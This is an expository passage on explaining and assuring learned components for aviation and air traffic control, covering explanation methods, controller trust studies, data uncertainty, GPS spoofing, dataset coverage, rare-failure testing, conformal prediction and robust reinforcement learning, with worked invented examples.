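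Many RL agents learn an action value, Q(s, a). It estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest value, but a single number does not show why that action scored best. If the reward is a sum of terms, the action value is also a sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with one part for each reward term c.

Engineers can therefore train a separate estimate for each term and let the agent choose by the total. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, in a simulated motorway task, an agent trained this way learned about as well as an ordinary one. For the two aircraft, the estimates might look like this:

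| Reward term | No instruction | Turn B left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping aircraft apart | −9.0 | −2.0 | +7.0 |
| Staying on the route | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Limiting instructions | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Bonus at the end | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| **Total** | **−7.5** | **−3.0** | **+4.5** |

The last column is a reward difference explanation, one of two formats described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The other, a minimal sufficient explanation, keeps the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 3.5 points, so the 7 points for keeping aircraft apart outweigh them on their own. A controller would need to see only that the turn is for separation.

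*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of this by having a language model rewrite the reward program so that it returns each term separately. Engineers should check that the rewritten terms still add up to the original reward, since otherwise the explanation describes a different objective.

Engineers can test the estimates by starting a simulator from the same state many times, letting the agent continue, and comparing the average result for each term with the table. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with six reward terms, playing a simple battle game, whose estimates did not match its behaviour. The estimates predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly units, even for many attacks on enemies, yet the trained agent never appeared to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option.

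The mismatch came from training, when the agent sometimes explored by acting at random and so hit friendly units. Its learning algorithm included the penalty for these random attacks in the action values, and the penalty stayed there after the random actions stopped. The agent chose its actions using these values, so they accurately showed the basis for its choice even though they were incorrect predictions of what would happen. An air traffic agent trained the same way could show a large separation penalty for a safe turn. The display still helped to expose the fault, since all eight study participants who noticed it had seen the split values.

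The method is less direct for agents like the one in Assurance Platform's case. That agent has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. Splitting the critic's estimate explains the critic, but the network that chooses actions may not always act in line with that estimate.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each input affects an output. Engineers change each input slightly and measure how much the output changes, or calculate this effect from the network's weights. They display the results as a heat map for an image or a bar chart for a list of measurements.

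In the example, moving either aircraft one mile closer to the crossing point changes the predicted gap by about 0.7 miles. If the policy responds to that gap, the map will show equal bars for the two distances, but not that only the difference between them matters or that moving A closer has the opposite effect to moving B closer.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied the method to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. The agent steered one simulated aircraft across a 40-mile square, around a circular no-fly zone with a 5-mile radius. At each step it could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right or keep its heading. The agent's six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

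On a sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the longest bars while the aircraft passed it, and the distance to the target dominated near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift of priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The experiment gives little support for that reading. The zone was always in the middle of the square, so its coordinates never changed during training. The network could learn to avoid it from the aircraft's own position, and had no examples of a different zone to learn from. The long bars show how the network's output would respond to a change that never occurred in training. A direct test would be to move the zone and check whether the aircraft still avoided it, but the study does not report one. The bars also measure effects on the highest action value, so an input that raises all three values equally would have a long bar but no effect on the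 choice. No controllers took part, so the study provides no evidence of whether such charts help them.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran tests of this kind on agents that played Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can open a tunnel through it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. The researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the explanation were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright, but its brightness depended on where the tunnel was.

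In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. The agent played worse, to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same, so they gave almost no indication of how its behaviour had changed. Nearby enemies also seemed more salient than distant ones, but measurements showed no substantial relationship between distance and salience, and moving an enemy closer had almost no effect on its salience.

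Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. The researchers conclude that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which engineers must then test. A controller cannot run such a test when a live display highlights an aircraft.

### A decision tree that imitates the policy

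Engineers can also record what a policy does in many states and fit a decision tree that makes the same choices. The reward trees for fast-jet handling scored an agent's behaviour, whereas this tree predicts its actions. For aircraft A and B, it might read:

1. Will the aircraft pass at least 5 miles apart? If so, give no instruction.
2. If not, will A reach the crossing point first? If so, turn B left, behind A.
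3. Otherwise, turn A right, behind B.

Engineers can measure the tree's faithfulness by how often it agrees with the policy on states not used to fit the tree, but a high figure can be misleading. With a penalty on instructions, the Bluebird agent issued an average of 14.5 instructions in a run of up to 300 steps. A tree that always answered "no instruction" would agree with the agent on about 95% of the steps in a full-length run but explain none of its instructions. Engineers therefore need to measure agreement separately on the steps where the policy acts and near the boundaries between actions.

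Recorded flights also cover only the states the original policy reaches. If the tree turns slightly differently, it soon reaches states for which it has no examples. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) reduce this problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They let the tree control the simulation, record what the original policy would have done in the new states, and fit the tree again, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

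Even so, a short tree may not be able to represent a complex policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared trees made by imitation with the best possible trees of limited size. The imitation trees performed worse because they were copying behaviour too complicated for their size. A tree with thousands of questions might copy the policy accurately, but a controller could not follow it. Vos and Verwer found it better to optimise a small tree for the task itself, though such a tree replaces the neural network and so no longer explains it.

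### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Assurance Platform gives the example that the agent would not have turned aircraft A if aircraft B had been 5 miles further away. In its case study, Assurance Platform argues that counterfactual explanations match how controllers reason about conflicts.

In the invented conflict, if B had been 4 miles further back, the aircraft would have passed 5.7 miles apart and the turn would have been unnecessary. An engineer can check the agent's response by moving B and running the policy again, so a single counterfactual is the easiest explanation to verify.

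If B had been 12 miles closer, it would have crossed ahead of A, again with a gap of 5.7 miles. This counterfactual and the first are both true, but a controller whose display gives only the first might wrongly conclude that the agent follows a rule of preferring B to be further away.

Moving B back also changes several things at once, including the distance between the aircraft, the predicted gap and the time until they pass. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters more than the factor under study. To separate the causes, an engineer could move both aircraft back 4 miles, which would keep the predicted gap at 2.8 miles but delay it by half a minute. If the agent then waited before turning B, time would be part of the explanation.

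Another test is whether similar cases produce similar explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that common search methods could fail this test. A slight change to a person's data could lead to a drastically different counterfactual, and they trained models for lending and crime prediction that exploited this weakness. A search through an air traffic network could have the same problem, although the models in the study were not control policies. Two almost identical conflicts might then produce unrelated explanations, each correct for its own case but useless for predicting the decision in the next.

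### What a readable model revealed about asthma

These methods try to explain a network after training. When people can read a model directly, they may find a fault that neither a test score nor an explanation of a single output would reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from the 1990s. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death.

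Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment reduced their death rate. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody had noticed.

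Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault. Those patients had received the same care, so the model would have scored well for predicting that they would survive.

Caruana and colleagues later used a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each measurement:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The model also includes contributions from some pairs of measurements. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph, and developers can change one without retraining the rest. The model found the asthma pattern again and was about as accurate as less readable alternatives. Identifying the pattern as a mistake still required someone who knew how hospitals treated asthma patients.

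Aviation records could contain similar patterns. Suppose supervisors divide a sector between two controllers whenever traffic is very heavy, and losses of separation are therefore rare at those times. A model trained on the records might learn that heavy traffic is safe. If the model were readable, an experienced supervisor could notice this before anyone used the model to decide when to divide a sector.

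### Studies with users and controllers

A faithful explanation is useful only if people make better decisions with it. Anderson and colleagues tested this with 124 people, none of them computer science students, who watched the agent in the battle game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw the action values split by reward term, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 points and saw any explanation given to their group after each prediction. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

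The group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither, but did not consistently predict the agent's choices better. At three of the 14 points, it had the lowest accuracy of the four groups and the group with neither display had the highest. Some participants said they had tried to take account of everything they had seen. The group with both displays had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others, but ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. A controller has far less time to decide, though also much more training.

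The European project MAHALO studied how air traffic controllers work with a machine learning system that detects and resolves conflicts. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, controllers were more open to a system whose solutions matched their own preferences and did not add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every proposal or to base decisions on the system's outputs without inspecting them.

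The controllers' wish to inspect the outputs supports the case for transparency, but it does not show that transparency improved their decisions. CORDIS reports no measured effect of transparency and gives no figures for the preference for familiar solutions. Controllers may accept a familiar solution more readily even when it is not the best one, and a system trained to match a controller's style may reproduce that controller's mistakes.

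Project Bluebird has begun working with controllers to study transparency. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon manage simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. It also showed Falcon's complete plans, whereas Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance.

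The markings helped controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers considered this no real threat because the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closed the gap by one mile every five minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Falcon's plans provided more information but were harder to interpret.

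Controllers could understand an agent's behaviour and still distrust its competence. Their confidence fell when it repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if its work does not meet their professional standards. The distrust may well have been justified here, since assessors had failed both agents on safety in Machine Basic Training. An explanation that helps a controller recognise a weak agent is useful even though it lowers trust.

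These findings are preliminary and qualitative, and the paper does not give the number of controllers who took part. Neither the rule-based Hawk nor the optimisation-based Falcon is a learned agent, so engineers can read directly from each program which aircraft it treated as relevant. For a neural network, they would have to infer this, perhaps from a saliency map, and the display could then misrepresent the agent's reasons. The study suggests what controllers would like to see, but it does not show whether that information can be extracted faithfully from a learned policy.

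*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another air traffic agent, which has different explanations for use at different times. One is a timeline that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the resulting change of plan. Instructors and controllers can replay it after an exercise. The designers consider it essential for validation but too detailed for routine work.

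### Interpretable models, tested performance and misplaced trust

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If a simple explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

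Rudin also rejects the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that the difference is often small or absent when the inputs are meaningful measurements, as they were in the pneumonia case. Her argument therefore applies more readily to an air traffic agent, whose inputs are distances, speeds and headings, than to a network that finds runways in camera images. The evidence from control tasks is mixed. In the fast-jet experiments, readable rewards reduced performance somewhat and did not make the agents themselves readable.

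Others consider tested performance more important than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. On this view, demanding an explanation may lead to the choice of a system that is easier to understand but less accurate and more harmful.

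Controllers already use tools that they know are sometimes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and interviewed 12 of them. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts shown by a detection tool were not real, and that users had to learn to recognise the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew from experience when to be careful. Controllers learned where the tools failed by using them daily and comparing notes with colleagues.

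Controllers can learn a tool's weaknesses through use only if it makes frequent errors that they can recognise and the tool stays the same. Such experience gives little protection against a failure that occurs once in a million flights. Controllers would have to relearn a network's weaknesses each time developers retrained it.

As the asthma case shows, a model can score well in tests on data that share its fault. But an explanation that may not reflect how the model works does not solve this problem. EASA treats evidence of performance as a prerequisite for explainability, stating that explainability is impractical without confidence that the component behaves as intended.

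A readable model or a clear explanation can also make people less critical. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal as well as for explanations added after training. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied people who judged the tone of reviews or answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

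An average can hide this effect. Suppose that in a trial an agent gives controllers 1,000 suggestions, 950 right and 50 wrong. The controllers accept more of both when the agent explains its suggestions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 855 of 950 | 931 of 950 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct decisions in total | 885 | 946 |
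| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 | 35 |

With explanations, controllers make 61 more correct decisions in total, but they also accept 15 more wrong suggestions. A controller who rejects good advice usually loses only the time needed to find another solution, whereas accepting bad advice may cause a loss of separation. Trials therefore need to include deliberately wrong suggestions and count the responses to them separately. Asking controllers whether they understand or trust the system cannot replace that count, because a misleading explanation can increase both reported understanding and reported trust.

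## Uncertain data from sensors, samples and simulators

A controller can fully understand an agent's suggestion and still make a bad decision if the suggestion was based on wrong positions. The fault may be in a sensor reading, the network's training examples, or the simulator used to train an RL agent.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a network predicts how close two aircraft will pass. Gusts push aircraft off their expected paths, so the prediction would often be wrong by about a mile even if the network had learned everything it could from its inputs. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The training data may also contain too few flights in a strong jet stream for the network to predict well there, which is epistemic uncertainty. Recording more jet-stream flights would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but it would only make the estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty more exact.

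The division depends on what the component can measure. If engineers add wind reports to its inputs, some of what looked like noise becomes predictable.

An ensemble can estimate the two parts separately. Engineers train several networks on the same data with different random seeds, and have each one output a prediction μ and its own estimate of the noise, σ. The variance, which is the square of the typical error, then splits into two parts:

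total variance = average of the σ² + variance of the μ

The first part is noise, and the second is disagreement between the networks. In this invented example, three networks predict a passing distance and each estimates the noise at 1 mile:

| Situation | Predictions (miles) | Noise part | Disagreement part | Typical error (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
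| Unfamiliar | 3, 6, 9 | 1 | 6 | 2.6 |

The average prediction is 6 miles in both cases, so a display that showed only the average would hide the difference. The networks in an ensemble can also all agree and still be wrong, because they share their training data. Several networks trained on the pneumonia records would probably all have learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

### Jamming and spoofing

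Interference, as well as random noise and a shortage of examples, can make data unreliable. Aircraft calculate their position from satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo, whose signals are extremely weak and carry no authentication. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) describes growing interference with these signals, particularly around conflict zones. Jamming blocks the signal, while spoofing sends false information to the receiver. Both can affect communication, surveillance and flight systems as well as navigation.

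A jammed receiver usually reports no position, so other systems can detect the fault. But a neural network still needs a number for that input. Developers have to decide whether to supply the last known position or a marker for missing data, and then include these cases in training.

Spoofing is harder to handle because the false position can look precise and plausible. Averaging many readings does not help when they all contain the same error, and a network trained only on true positions has had no false ones to learn from. Checking how far the position moves between readings can catch crude attempts. An aircraft flying 8 miles a minute covers 0.8 miles in six seconds, so a jump of 3 miles in that time must be false. But a false position that drifts by an extra 0.05 miles every six seconds would pass the check and be 3 miles out after six minutes.

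Detecting a slow drift requires an independent source, such as radar or ground beacons. From June 2030, European rules will restrict most conventional navigation procedures in favour of procedures that can depend on satellite signals. EASA has concluded that these rules need amending to address the harmful effects of the restrictions and to support backup arrangements.

### Completeness and representativeness

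A network can also learn the wrong thing from accurate measurements if the examples leave out part of the operation. EASA expects developers to check that a dataset is complete, meaning that it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative, meaning that its distribution is similar to that of the inputs the component will receive.

These aims can conflict. If one approach in 10,000 involves a steep roll far from the runway, a representative set of 10,000 images will contain about one example, from which a network will learn little. Developers need to add more such images, which makes the set less representative.

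The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on two years of research for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The research included trials of methods for assessing both properties. One trial used 94,404,960 samples for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The researchers sorted the samples into danger classes that they chose for demonstration.

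| Class | Time until loss of vertical separation | Share | Distance between aircraft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | 0 to 10 s | 40% | up to 500 ft | 2.6% |
| High risk | 11 to 20 s | 10% | 501 to 1,000 ft | 2.6% |
| Average risk | 21 to 40 s | 10% | 1,001 to 2,000 ft | 0% |
| Safe | over 40 s | 40% | over 2,000 ft | 94.9% |

The data nominally failed both measures. The MLEAP Consortium attributed the distance result to its own choice of classes and stressed that the trial demonstrates a method and is not an assessment of the data.

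The sample counts suggest that the shares of the time classes reflect how closely the designers spaced the time values, rather than how often drones meet other aircraft. The network's task in this trial is to reproduce lookup tables, and every time class contains an exact multiple of 9,440,496 samples, as would be expected if the table combined each of ten time values with the same set of other values.

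A trial on 75,836 air traffic radio recordings shows that training a speech recogniser and estimating its error rate in service can require different data. The recordings failed on gender representativeness because women spoke in 25% of them but make up 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide. This mismatch is probably an advantage for training, since a matching set would contain far fewer women's voices. To estimate the error rate in service, developers would have to reweight the recordings.

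The consortium concluded that the field is immature. Most of the methods it tried were not designed specifically to measure completeness or representativeness, and all of them needed expert interpretation. It recommends using several methods together, both before and after training.

EASA's guidance suggests statistical tests for representativeness but sets no numerical thresholds. One is the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference between the data and the target distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found it unsuitable for large datasets. For example, suppose half of all approaches should come from the left, and 50.5% of those in the data do. With 1,000 records, the test statistic is 0.1, well below the usual limit of 3.8. With a million records,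 it is 100, so the larger dataset fails even though its mix is identical.

Stefani and colleagues instead recommend measures of the size of the difference, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of a condition and Q(x) is its share in the data. D is zero for a perfect match and 0.00005 in the example above, whatever the number of records. The researchers call a value below 0.05 excellent, one from 0.05 to 0.15 good, and one of 0.5 or more a failure, but they offer these thresholds as a guide, not a regulatory limit.

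A dataset can get a good score even if it has no examples of some condition. To keep D finite, the method treats a missing condition as having a share of one in a million. If that condition makes up 1% of the operation, D is about 0.08, which counts as good. A separate completeness check then examines pairs of parameters. It could catch missing crosswind landings in rain, but might overlook a gap that appears only when crosswind, rain and dusk coincide.

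The target distribution is also uncertain. Cappi and colleagues point out that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather, so the right mix depends on where the aircraft will land. Stefani and colleagues prefer to take the target from real-world data, then from simulation, and last from physical assumptions or experts. If the target comes from a simulation, matching it shows only that the dataset agrees with that simulation.

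### Runway images from five generators

Public data from real landings are scarce, so Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built the *LARD* runway dataset mostly from synthetic images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. The 2026 version lets researchers test how much the choice of image generator matters.

Bougacha and colleagues chose 260 busy airports with about 980 runways. They rendered the same aircraft positions with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). After they removed faulty images, about 110,000 remained. They used about half the airports for training and the rest for testing, so no test runway had appeared in training. They trained eleven detectors of the same design: five on images from one of these tools each, five on images from all the tools but one, and one on images from all five.

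The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of new airports but poorly on images from every other generator. The detectors trained on ArcGIS and on Bing Maps, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, worked reasonably well on each other's images. The detector trained on all five generators had the best average score. Leaving out one generator usually made little difference, though the detector trained without Google Earth images did better on Flight Simulator images than the one trained on all five.

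A developer who had used only X-Plane would have seen good results on unseen airports and no sign of the problem. The experiment supports using several generators, but all the test images were synthetic, so it does not show how well any of the detectors would work with a real camera. All the images also show clear weather.

One runway detector, tested on 53,610 runways inside its operational design domain (ODD), scored 0.97 out of 1 when its box had to overlap the true one by at least half, and 0.81 when it had to overlap by at least three quarters. Later stages of a landing system work out the aircraft's position from what is inside the box, so the lower score may matter more.

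Labels are another source of error. The public database that supplied the runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres. With this camera, a sideways error of 3 metres shifts a corner by about 10 pixels at 280 metres, but by less than half a pixel at 6,000 metres. Random errors would largely average out over many runways, but the network would learn to reproduce a consistent offset. The researchers therefore located the corners again from above for every generator.

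### How many trials a rare failure needs

A dataset can be accurate and representative but far too small to reveal a rare failure. If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n.

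| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

An airline with 100 aircraft, each landing five times a day, would take about 164 years to make 30 million landings. Strictly, the count starts again whenever developers retrain the network.

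Flights are not independent either. Aircraft that land at the same airport on the same day share its fog, lighting and runway markings, so a fault that affects one will probably affect others. A common correction for grouped data gives the effective number of trials:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of flights in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 flights per group and a correlation of only 0.1, 30 million landings give as much information as about 1.4 million independent ones. The limit on the failure rate would then be roughly 2 in a million, about 20 times the target.

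In the extreme case, whether a detector fails depends only on the airport. The runway dataset has about 130 test airports, so a detector that made no mistakes at any of them might still fail at 2.3% of airports, no matter how many images of each were tested. This figure also assumes that the airports were sampled at random, but the researchers started with the 300 busiest and removed those with poor satellite pictures.

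Developers can test more efficiently by treating difficult conditions separately. If 1% of landings are in fog, 300,000 independent foggy landings without a failure would limit fog's contribution to the overall failure rate to 1 in 10 million. Developers would still need evidence for the other 99% of landings, and would probably have to simulate many of the foggy ones.

### Conformal prediction and distribution shift

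Tests measure how often a component is wrong overall, but a controller needs to know how far to trust one particular output. Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any network. For the predicted passing distance, it works as follows:

1. Engineers take past cases that they kept out of training, say 99 pairs of aircraft, and measure the error of each prediction.
2. They sort the errors by size. For 95% coverage they take the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 1.8 miles.
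3. They add 1.8 miles on either side of every new prediction.

A prediction of 7.5 miles becomes a range of 5.7 to 9.3, which is entirely above the required 5 miles. A prediction of 6 miles becomes 4.2 to 7.8, which does not rule out a loss of separation. For an image classifier, the method produces a set of possible labels instead of a range.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This requires no assumption about the network or how the errors are distributed, but to allow only one miss in 10 million, engineers would need at least 9,999,999 past cases. With fewer, the method can guarantee only an unlimited range.

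The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Suppose the range contains the true distance on every flight in good weather but on only half of those in storms. If storms affect 10% of flights, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, as promised, even though a controller dealing with a storm is relying on a range that is wrong half the time.

The coverage guarantee no longer holds when the data distribution shifts. If the component moves to a region where 40% of flights meet storms, coverage falls to 80%, even though the network is unchanged. In other cases, the relation between input and answer changes. For example, if an airport repaints its runway markings in a slightly different place, the same view of the markings corresponds to a different aircraft position.

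Engineers can recalibrate the margin while the system is in service if they learn the actual outcomes soon enough. The National Academies give the example of road users, whose actual paths become known a few seconds after a prediction. Recalibration is harder in air traffic control. If a controller sees a predicted pass of 4 miles and turns one of the aircraft, nobody finds out how close they would have come, and these missing outcomes are concentrated in the most dangerous cases.

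### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Test results hold only for inputs like those used in development, so *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls it essential to ensure that inputs in operation fit the expected distribution. As with an operational design domain (ODD), this means checking combinations of values as well as each variable's range.

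One common detector measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of numbers that describe the input, often taken from inside the network. μ is their average over the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose heavy aircraft usually land faster than light ones, with a correlation of 0.9 between weight and landing speed. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance d of 1.5. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in weight but 1.5 below average in speed has a distance of 6.7, so the detector would flag it.

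If z comes from inside the network, the detector can miss anything the network has learned to ignore. A network trained only on empty runways may give a runway with a lorry on it almost the same z as an empty one. For their own method, Christensen and colleagues rejected the option of training a separate network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because it would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

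Detectors of rare events also raise many false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 99% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it flags 99 unfamiliar and 9,999 familiar ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. The network may also get an unfamiliar input right.

### Acting on several possible states

A component can also take uncertainty into account when it chooses an action. Instead of a single estimate of the situation, it keeps a probability for each possible state s, which researchers call a belief, b(s). After taking action a and receiving a new observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

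b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum predicts where the aircraft may have moved, and the first factor favours the states that fit the new observation.

Suppose an aircraft is level with probability 90% and climbing towards another with probability 10%. Giving no instruction scores 0 if it is level and −100 if it is climbing, while instructing a turn scores −2 either way. An agent that uses only the most likely state gives no instruction. If the agent instead averages the scores over both states, weighted by probability, as the ACAS X collision avoidance systems do, the expected score is −10 for no instruction and −2 for a turn, so it instructs the aircraft to turn.

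Suppose the next reading shows a rise of 100 feet, which noise produces 20% of the time when the aircraft is level and which appears 80% of the time when it is climbing. The probability of a climb becomes 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Simple averaging does not account for the possible benefit of waiting for such a reading. Methods that do must plan over all possible beliefs, which quickly becomes impractical as problems grow.

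The result is reliable only if the assumed sensor errors are realistic. If designers assume that satellite positions are always accurate to within a few metres, a spoofed signal will cause the component to report a false position with high confidence. They can reduce this risk by including "the receiver is being spoofed" among the possible states, but they then have to estimate how likely spoofing is.

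### Training for a simulator that is wrong

RL agents face the same problem as the X-Plane detector, because a policy may depend on details of one simulator. A common remedy, domain randomisation, changes the simulator for every training run. It might draw a new wind, rate of turn and pilot's response time from ranges chosen by engineers. The agent then maximises its average return over these versions:

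maximise over π: average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

J(π, ξ) is the return of policy π in version ξ of the simulator. Varying the simulator discourages the policy from relying on any single version, but it cannot correct a fault that all versions share, such as the numerical error that gave Feldt's braking programs a perfect score.

Like a limit on average cost, an average over simulators can hide a rare disaster. Robust RL instead chooses the policy that does best in the worst version within a set U:

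maximise over π: minimum over ξ in U of J(π, ξ)

The table compares three invented policies for keeping two aircraft apart. The average assumes that 98.9% of pilots respond in 10 seconds, 1% respond in 60 seconds and 0.1% never respond.

| Policy | Response in 10 s | Response in 60 s | No response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn late | 10 | −50 | −100 | 9.3 |
| Turn early | 8 | 7 | −100 | 7.9 |
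| Always keep aircraft far apart | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Training on the average favours the late turn. Robust training with delays of up to 60 seconds favours the early turn, whose worst score is 7. If the set of cases also includes pilots who never respond, robust training favours keeping all aircraft far apart, which greatly reduces capacity. The choice of set therefore largely determines the policy, and engineers have to justify that choice as they would an operational design domain.

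Many algorithms apply the worst case at every step:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × min over P in U of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, and P gives the probabilities of the next state. This makes the calculation manageable, but it unrealistically allows the wind to change direction every six seconds in whatever way does the most harm. The resulting policy may be more cautious than the real uncertainty warrants.

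The National Academies warn that a single robust solution may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggest combining robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by switching between models. An agent that had seen a pilot respond quickly could then plan for shorter delays. If the agent misjudged the current conditions, it would lose the protection that robustness provides, so the adaptation needs testing.

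### When a component hands work back

Most of these methods let a component report that it is unsure and leave the decision to a person. The reports will tend to come together, because bad weather makes inputs less familiar and traffic harder to manage at the same time. In this invented example, storms occur in 5% of working hours:

| | Decisions per hour | Share handed back | Decisions handed back per hour |
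|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Storm hour | 60 | 40% | 24 |

The component handles about 90% of decisions over a year. For most of the year, the controller receives only one unfinished problem an hour, but in a storm one arrives every two and a half minutes. The controller has little time during a storm, and each problem takes time to understand because the controller has not been following that traffic closely.

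A developer can make the component look safer by having it hand more cases back to the controller, because any errors that follow then count as the controller's.

Trials should measure how the component and the controller perform together, particularly in the busiest periods. A requirement could limit how many decisions the component hands back to the controller in any 15 minutes and set a minimum warning time for each. If the component cannot meet those limits in a storm, the airspace manager could reduce traffic before the storm arrives, while the controller still has time to take over.

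## Proving properties of a network and limiting it in operation

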